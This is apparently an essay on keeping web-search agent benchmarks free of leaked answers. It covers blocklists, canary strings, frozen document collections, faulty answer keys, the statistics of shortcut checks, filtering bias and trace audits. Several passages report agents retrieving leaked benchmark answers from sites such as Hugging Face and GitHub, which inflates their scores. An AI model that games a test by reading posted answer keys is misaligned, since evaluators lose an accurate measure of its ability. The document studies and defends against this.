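| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
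| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

Agents-A1 had the most leaks and depended on them most, and its score fell by 5.1 points. Apodex-mini had more leaks than DeepSeek but lost fewer points, because it could answer most of the affected questions without them. An evaluator therefore can't correct every agent's score by the same amount. Blocking also changed the ranking. Pang and colleagues' own agent, at 61.6%, ranked below Agents-A1 before blocking and above it afterwards.

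An agent can also skip the search results and open an address it remembers. *Iris* (2026), another search agent, therefore enforces its blocklist at three points. It removes Hugging Face's dataset and demonstration pages from search results, refuses requests to read them, and checks the blocklist again when the model supplies an address from memory.

A blocklist covers only the copies that somebody has found, and query trails are especially hard to list because many ordinary websites could generate them. A broad rule can also remove legitimate evidence. For example, a rule against the name of GAIA, one of the benchmarks Pang and colleagues used, could hide pages about the Gaia space telescope. Blocking all of GitHub could make a question about software unanswerable. When scores fall after blocking, the evaluator should check that the agent can still reach the intended evidence.

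### Marker strings and withheld answers

Many builders put a canary string in their files, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI developers recognise the benchmark and leave it out of training data. An evaluator could also use it to filter search results, but it works only if every copy includes it. Han and colleagues found many copies on Hugging Face without the string, and some users had removed it from HLE and GPQA questions.

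Developers also have to act on the marker. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests whether models can reproduce benchmark questions by letting them continue writing after they have answered one. If a model next writes another question from the same benchmark, with its options and correct answer, that question has leaked. The match must be exact apart from capital letters and spacing, so this method misses paraphrases. A model that has memorized the answers can use them without finding them online, so neither a filter nor a search engine without copies will stop it.

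Builders can instead withhold the answers or the whole test. Some require users to request access before downloading the test. HLE and GPQA both had this requirement on Hugging Face, but people with access had uploaded open copies, and Perplexity's agents found those. Publishing the questions without the answers helps more than restricting downloads, although someone can still solve a question and post the answer.

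*Relay-Bench* (2026), which tests chains of reasoning with web search allowed, keeps every question private, partly because a blocklist needs regular updating. Outsiders therefore can't inspect the questions for errors or shortcuts. A private question can also leak during the test, since an agent may copy its wording into a search box, leaving traces of it on a commercial website.

### Replacing the questions

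If a question has leaked, the builder can write a new one. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) automates this with software that follows links on the live web and generates complex questions, 400 in English and 400 in Chinese. Its builders plan to keep adding questions about new facts and to retire those that have become too widely known. New facts also protect against answers from memory, at least for a while.

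Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If an agent scores 60% on the spring questions and 50% on the autumn ones, it may no longer be benefiting from leaked answers, or the autumn questions may be harder. The human solvers in *LiveBrowseComp* provided a check on difficulty, but a builder would have to repeat that lengthy process for each new set. A simpler method is to keep some questions from the previous set and run the same agents on the old and new questions. New questions also have to go through all the other checks.

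### Freezing the documents

Another approach is to keep the questions but have agents search a fixed collection of documents instead of the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of 100,195 documents. A copy of a question and its answer posted later can't enter the collection, and every agent searches the same material, whenever it is tested.

BrowseComp provides questions and answers but no list of supporting pages, so the researchers had to find those pages to build the collection. They gave each question and its answer to o3, which searched for pages supporting each clue. They dropped 124 questions for which o3 returned no usable evidence and 137 with at least one page they couldn't download. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005, marking the passages that supported each clue and looking for more pages where necessary.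 After this check, 830 of the original 1,266 questions remained.

To add distractors, the researchers used GPT-4o to break each question into about seven simpler queries and collected up to 100 Google results for each query. The final collection averages 6.1 supporting documents and 76 distractors per question.

A fixed collection makes it easy to run a full-evidence condition. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. When it had to search for them, it scored 14.58% with a keyword search tool and 35.42% with a stronger one. Most of the questions can therefore be answered from the collection, and GPT-4.1's main difficulty was finding the evidence.

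Questions that are hard to answer from the whole web may be easier to answer from a small collection built around them. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding about 9.7 million other web documents to their collection. With the stronger search tool, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.36% to 7.11% and Search-R1's fell from 10.36% to 8.33%. With keyword search, both scores rose slightly. The researchers conclude that the smaller collection is challenging enough, but their evidence is limited because both models did badly from the start. A strong agent might lose much more in the larger collection.

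If the Google results used to build a frozen collection included a page with a BrowseComp answer, that page will stay in the collection, where every agent can find it. The builder should therefore search the collection for copies of the questions before using it. This is much easier than searching the web.

*CORE* (2026) tests its search method for agents on two collections not built around BrowseComp's questions. One contains about 553 million web documents, more than 5,000 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus. The other, used for a set of 232 questions, contains about six million Wikipedia articles as they stood on November 1, 2023. BrowseComp appeared in 2025, so the Wikipedia collection can't contain copies of it, but it also can't support questions about anything after its 2023 cutoff.

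A model can still use what it has already learned, even when the collection is perfectly clean. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without access to the web or files.

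## What a passed check shows

Suppose an agent with text search but no photograph tries the Tarnwick question and doesn't answer "Vienna". The builder concludes that the question needs the photograph. That conclusion rests on three premises, and so does the conclusion from every other leak check:

1. The solver failed without the evidence.
2. It would have succeeded if there had been a shortcut.
3. The solvers, search engines and web pages will be much the same when other people use the benchmark.

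One correct answer without the intended evidence shows that a shortcut exists, unless the answer was a lucky guess. A failure to answer does little to show that no shortcut exists unless all three premises hold, and any of them can be false without the builder noticing.

### When the solver was marked wrong by mistake

A question can pass these checks because its answer key is wrong. If the question's author misread the dictionary entry and put Prague in the key, the scorer will mark Vienna wrong whether a model remembers it, finds it in a snippet or reads it on the tourist page. The question will pass the closed-book test, the blind test and the search check, however often the builder repeats them, unless a solver happens to guess Prague or finds a posted copy of the key.

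Difficult benchmarks can contain many of these questions. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of 202 text-only physics questions from HLE. The scorer rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists reviewed those 98 and found a faulty question or key in 86 cases and a scoring error in four. The model was at fault in the other eight. The study was measuring skill at physics, not looking for shortcuts, but a builder who checks for shortcuts also infers from a rejected answer that the model genuinely failed. Here that inference would have been unjustified for 90 of the 98 questions.

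Scorers also reject correct answers because of how they are written. One question in PHYBench, another physics benchmark, asks for the tension in a rope in terms of a ball's weight, *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), which equals the key's √6*P*/18, but PHYBench's scoring program compares how expressions are written and gave no credit. Scoring errors accounted for 40 of the 56 PHYBench questions on which the model never got full credit.

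Search benchmarks have faulty questions too. While building BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues found a BrowseComp question about a book whose author later returned to acting. The author and the actor were two people with the same name, so nobody fits the description. *Bathys* (2026), a report on a search agent, lists misspelled names in BrowseComp's answer key and a question that two actors fit. People confirmed ten errors in 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions after reviewing cases flagged by *FineVerify* (2026), a method for checking an agent's answer clue by clue. The true number may be higher, because they reviewed only the flagged cases. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed 668 of HLE's 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

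An agent can find a leaked answer and still be marked wrong. Pang and colleagues describe an agent that opened a GitHub page while working on a BrowseComp question. Somebody had used the page to report a misspelled surname in the answer key, so the page contained the answer in both spellings. The scorer still marked the agent wrong, and the published excerpt doesn't include the reason. A builder who looked only at the scores would have counted this question as safe.

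The full-evidence condition, which guards against the floor effect, also exposes many wrong keys, because a solver with the right pages will keep giving an answer that is marked wrong. Rejected answers from a leak check can also help find wrong keys. If three models without the photograph all answer "Vienna" and the key has "Prague", someone should check the key against the dictionary again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, manually reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right and found two wrong keys in a 28-question school exam.

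*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) picks out suspect questions by how success on each one correlates with success on others, then passes them to experts. If the answer key is so wrong that every model fails a question, the results have no variation to correlate, and only a manual review will find the fault.

### Shortcuts that need a scrap of the evidence

A solver may also fail because the test removed the shortcut along with the evidence. Feng and colleagues showed this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers had been checking such data by training a model on the second sentences alone and treating the pairs it got wrong as hard.

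Feng and colleagues made three copies of every sentence pair, gave each copy a different label and replaced the first sentence with that label. A model that sees only the second sentence gets three identical inputs with three different answers, so it can't get more than one in three right, and the dataset passes the check. But a model that sees both sentences can read the answer from the first one.

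Training a model on the first sentences alone would reveal that, so they built another version that neither check can detect. They added a code word to each sentence, and the two code words together determine the label.

| | B in the second sentence | D in the second sentence | F in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in the first sentence | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| C in the first sentence | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
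| E in the first sentence | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so one code word alone doesn't help a model predict the label. A model that sees both code words can get every pair right without understanding either sentence.

The researchers then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. Their model got 88.28% of the pairs right with both sentences and 70.10% with the second sentence alone. When they added just the last noun of the first sentence, it got 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs it had missed. In one of these, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". The noun would not help a person, but the model correctly answered that the sentences contradict each other, probably because children near cameras in the training examples tend to be smiling.

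The Tarnwick photograph could contain a scrap like this. Suppose the builder has deleted the ropeworks from the question, but the photograph shows a van outside the library with "Tarn Valley Plumbing" on its side. The question passes the check because an agent without the photograph has no place name to search for. But an agent given the photograph can read the name on the van, search for "Tarn Valley library 1908" and find the town without comparing the dome to anything. To catch this, the builder would have to blur only the dome and doorway. In general, a check is more informative if it withholds only the detail that the question is about.

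A builder can't think of every shortcut in advance, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset. Its builders selected wrong options that fooled a group of classifiers, some of which saw only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model that saw all of the input, then solved the dataset easily.

### How much three failures prove

An agent that can find a shortcut won't find it every time. If it finds the shortcut in a share *p* of its runs, then *n* independent runs will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a shortcut that the agent finds in 20% of runs, a builder who relies on three runs will pass the question 51% of the time (0.8³ = 0.512).

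| Share of runs that find the shortcut | Chance that three runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 51.2% | 14 |
| 5% | 85.7% | 59 |

By the same formula, an agent that finds a shortcut in 63% of its runs will still miss it three times in a row about one time in 20. So at the usual 95% standard, three failures rule out only shortcuts that the agent would find in more than about 63% of its runs.

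How much the missed shortcuts matter depends on how often later agents find them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 draft questions have a shortcut that the checker finds in 20% of runs. If the checker runs each question three times and every question whose shortcut it finds is removed, about 51 of the 100 remain in a benchmark of roughly 950 questions. Agents no better than the checker at finding these shortcuts would gain at most about one percentage point from them (51 × 0.2 ≈ 10 answers). An agent that always finds them could gain more than five points.

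Runs of the same agent are also less independent than the formula assumes, because they often start with the same query. If an agent finds shortcuts 20% of the time on average, it may always find a fifth of them and never find the rest, in which case 59 runs are no better than one. Changing the model, search engine or instructions is then more useful than repeating the run. More runs also produce more lucky guesses. With a one-in-100 chance of guessing a name, 14 runs will include at least one correct guess about 13% of the time, so the builder should read the trace of a lone success before deleting the question.

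A builder could measure how good the checking agent is by taking questions with known shortcuts, like the 13 that Song and colleagues removed from BearCubs, mixing them into a new batch, and counting how many the agent solves without the intended evidence. If it solves only eight of the 13, its failures on the rest of the batch are weak evidence that those questions have no shortcuts. The measured rate will probably overstate the agent's ability, because known shortcuts are likely to be easier to find than ones nobody has noticed.

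### When the web or the models change

Search results can change even when the pages don't. A search engine may move the tourist site into the first five results or show a different sentence in its snippet. The pages can also change. The tourist site might add a paragraph about Corrow, or the town might take down its history page, which would leave the question without its intended route to the answer. A newer model may also be able to answer where Corrow studied without searching.

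Song and colleagues plan to replace a BearCubs question when its pages change or when somebody posts the answer to a multimodal question as text. They report that most runs took place between February 23 and March 1, 2025, but that Google Deep Research ran in late May and ChatGPT Agent in July. The agents therefore didn't all search the same version of the web. This difference probably doesn't explain ChatGPT Agent's lead of almost 30 points over the next-best agent, but it might explain a lead of three points.

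For other people to repeat a leak check, the builder has to publish more than its date.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Date, search provider, country and language | Rankings and snippets depend on them |
| Model version, settings and full prompt | An agent told not to guess will fail more often |
| Tools and their limits | An agent can't use text that its page reader cuts off |
| Every query, with the titles and snippets returned | Others can see which searches nobody tried |
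| Copies of the pages opened | A later reader can tell whether a page has changed |
| Sites and pages blocked | A shortcut may reappear when another evaluator allows them |
| The result of every run | Others can work out how common a missed shortcut could be |
| Answer key and scoring instructions | A corrected key can turn a failure into a success |

Wu and colleagues publish many of these settings for VisSearch-Bench. Their agents used Serper for web and image searches and SerpApi for reverse image searches, and they saw images at no more than 1,536 pixels on the longer side. Such limits affect which shortcuts an agent can reach. If "Vienna" came after the first 12,000 characters of the tourist page, these agents couldn't read it there, but an agent whose page reader had a higher limit could.

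Good records also help explain a leak that turns up later. The builder can run the new agent on the saved pages and the old agent on the current web. If the new agent succeeds even on the saved pages and the old agent fails even on the current web, the model has improved. If both agents succeed on the current web but fail on the saved pages, the web has changed. This won't always be possible, since companies withdraw old models and a new agent may request pages that nobody saved.

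### The cost of deleting what a model solves

Many benchmark builders, including BrowseComp's, run a strong model on their draft questions and reject the ones it solves. If the model had all the intended evidence, this also removes sound questions.

Deleting solved questions also raises the share of faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts have wrong answer keys and a model with all the evidence solves 80% of the other 950. Deleting the solved questions leaves 190 sound ones and all 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. If the builder deletes only the questions a model solves without the image, say 30% of the sound ones, the share rises to only 7%. HLE's physics questions are an extreme case. According to the audit, at least 43% of the 202 questions were faulty, but the figure was 88% among those that GPT-5.6-Sol never got right.

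Filtering a benchmark with one model also biases it against that model. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 questions, including 400 that both solve. If the builder deletes every question A solved, 400 remain. A can solve none of these unless it does better on a second try, while B can solve 200. A now scores about 0% and B about 50%, although they did equally well on the full set.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this kind of bias in older language tests using a method called AFLite. AFLite starts from a chosen model's internal representation of each example, repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of the data, and removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right. They ran it on four datasets, with 18 models as the filter.

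Stronger filters produced harder tests for nearly every model. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%. But the models' ranking depended on which one was used for filtering. All except the weakest models ranked several places lower on the test filtered with them, and none ranked higher.

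Some of the changes in ranking are noise. Chance on MNLI is about 33%, and when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few answers can change the order. But noise doesn't explain why models repeatedly ranked lower on questions they had been used to filter. Phang and colleagues saw signs of the same effect when people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large, the target in the later rounds of the ANLI dataset, scored well below chance on questions from those rounds.

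The filters also favoured disputed examples. Five people had labelled each example in MNLI's and SNLI's test data, and the stronger the filter, the less these people agreed about the examples it kept. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A comparison of models on such a test depends heavily on the labels that people agreed on least.

Phang and colleagues think filtering with several different models may spread the disadvantage more evenly and make the ranking steadier, though it takes much more computing. They don't expect it to help with disputed examples, because all the filters tended to keep those. It won't help with wrong answer keys either, because several models will be marked wrong as easily as one. Phang and colleagues also advise against judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it, so a builder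 should at least mark that score on the leaderboard.

Human checks are the better remedy for faulty questions. Ansari and colleagues had experts review all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics. The experts found 30 faulty questions and repaired 29 of them, and GPT-5.6-Sol's average score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Such a review is best done after the filtering, because reviewers in the invented example would find the same 50 wrong keys by reading 240 questions instead of 1,000.

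Neither reply does much to address obscurity. Models know more about famous buildings than about Tarnwick's library, so a filter that deletes questions they can answer from memory will leave questions on subjects few people ask about. That may be acceptable in a test of searching, but the scores will be a weaker measure of how an agent handles ordinary requests.

### Reading the traces of correct answers

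A leak check looks for routes that an agent could take, but someone has to read the agent's traces to learn which route it took. Song and colleagues did this for BearCubs and sorted each agent's correct answers by source. They counted a source as primary if it was reliable or named in the question, and as secondary if it was unreliable or not mentioned in the question.

| Agent | Correct answers | Primary source | Secondary source | No source |
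|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 13 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Google Deep Research | 26 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI Operator | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 73 | 72 | 0 | 1 |

OpenAI's Deep Research gave 40 correct answers, but 15 of them (37.5%) relied on a secondary source or no source. (The paper's discussion gives 38.5%, but its counts support the lower figure.) OpenAI's Deep Research scored 36.0% and Google's scored 23.4%, but each found 25 answers in primary sources, so OpenAI's entire lead came from answers with weaker support or none.

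Some of those 15 answers may not be shortcuts, because a site that the question didn't name can still be accurate. The classification must also have been difficult, because Deep Research's traces gave only the address of each site, not the page. For a question about a tree on a university campus, the agent logged 46 visits to eight site addresses, and a reader can't tell from these which page, if any, supplied the answer.

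Some benchmarks include the audit in their scoring. MM-BrowseComp, a 2025 benchmark of 224 expert-written questions, uses checklists of the key reasoning steps. According to Wu and colleagues, its scores include ordinary accuracy, an average checklist score and strict accuracy, which gives credit only when an agent has both the correct answer and the required supporting evidence.

A checklist for the Tarnwick question might have three items: the photograph shows the library in Tarnwick, Ida Corrow designed it, and she studied in Vienna. An agent that guessed Vienna would be right under ordinary accuracy but not under strict accuracy. An agent that found Corrow's drawing in the Vienna school's catalogue could satisfy a checklist of facts, but it would fail one that required the town's history page. Listing facts is fairer unless the benchmark is meant to test the use of a particular source.

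An agent that worked backwards can also get full marks on a checklist. It could see "studied in Vienna" in a snippet, then look up the library and its architect and complete every item. Because the order of events matters, Deng and colleagues record whether an agent names the answer before any retrieved text contains it.

Despite its name, the Process Score in VisSearch-Bench measures how well the submitted answer matches the reference answer. A language model compares the two and is instructed to ignore the search process. In tasks that ask for a table, the score is 2*C*/(*M* + *N*), where *N* is the number of rows in the reference table, *M* is the number the agent submitted and *C* is the number it got completely right. An agent that submits ten rows against a reference of ten and gets eight right scores 0.8, whether it inspected ten pictures or guessed. The score therefore can't show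 what evidence the agent used, but Wu and colleagues save the traces, so a separate audit is possible.

A complete trace is most reliable as evidence of what didn't happen. If no tool returned the tour poster, the agent can't have read the colour of the singer's tie from it. If the agent names Vienna before any tool result contains the answer in any form, it remembered the city, guessed it or worked it out from something else.

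It is harder to show that an agent used what it retrieved. In *LiveBrowseComp*, Fan and colleagues found that agents often ignored supporting documents that their own searches had returned. Pang and colleagues recorded traces of agents reading leaked benchmark answers, but they caution that this doesn't prove that every matching answer came from the leak. The agent's own explanation isn't proof either, since an agent that already believed the answer was Vienna could still write that the dictionary confirmed it.

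Labelled documents make the reading less subjective. BrowseComp-Plus distinguishes documents that are relevant to a question from those sufficient to derive the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) classifies an error as a failure to use evidence only if the agent's searches had returned a sufficient document. The same standard can be applied to correct answers. If an agent answered correctly without retrieving a sufficient document, it must have combined several others, relied on memory, guessed or found something that the labellers missed. A person can then check which of these happened.

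Clean traces don't replace the leak checks, because an agent may take the long route to Vienna every time while a shorter one exists.

A builder can test whether a page affected the answer by altering it. In a fixed collection of documents, the builder can replace "Vienna" with "Prague" in the dictionary entry and run the agent again several times. If it now usually answers "Prague", it was relying on the entry. If it still answers "Vienna", its memory or another page was enough. An agent with the right answer in memory may also report the conflict, so the builder has to read the traces too.
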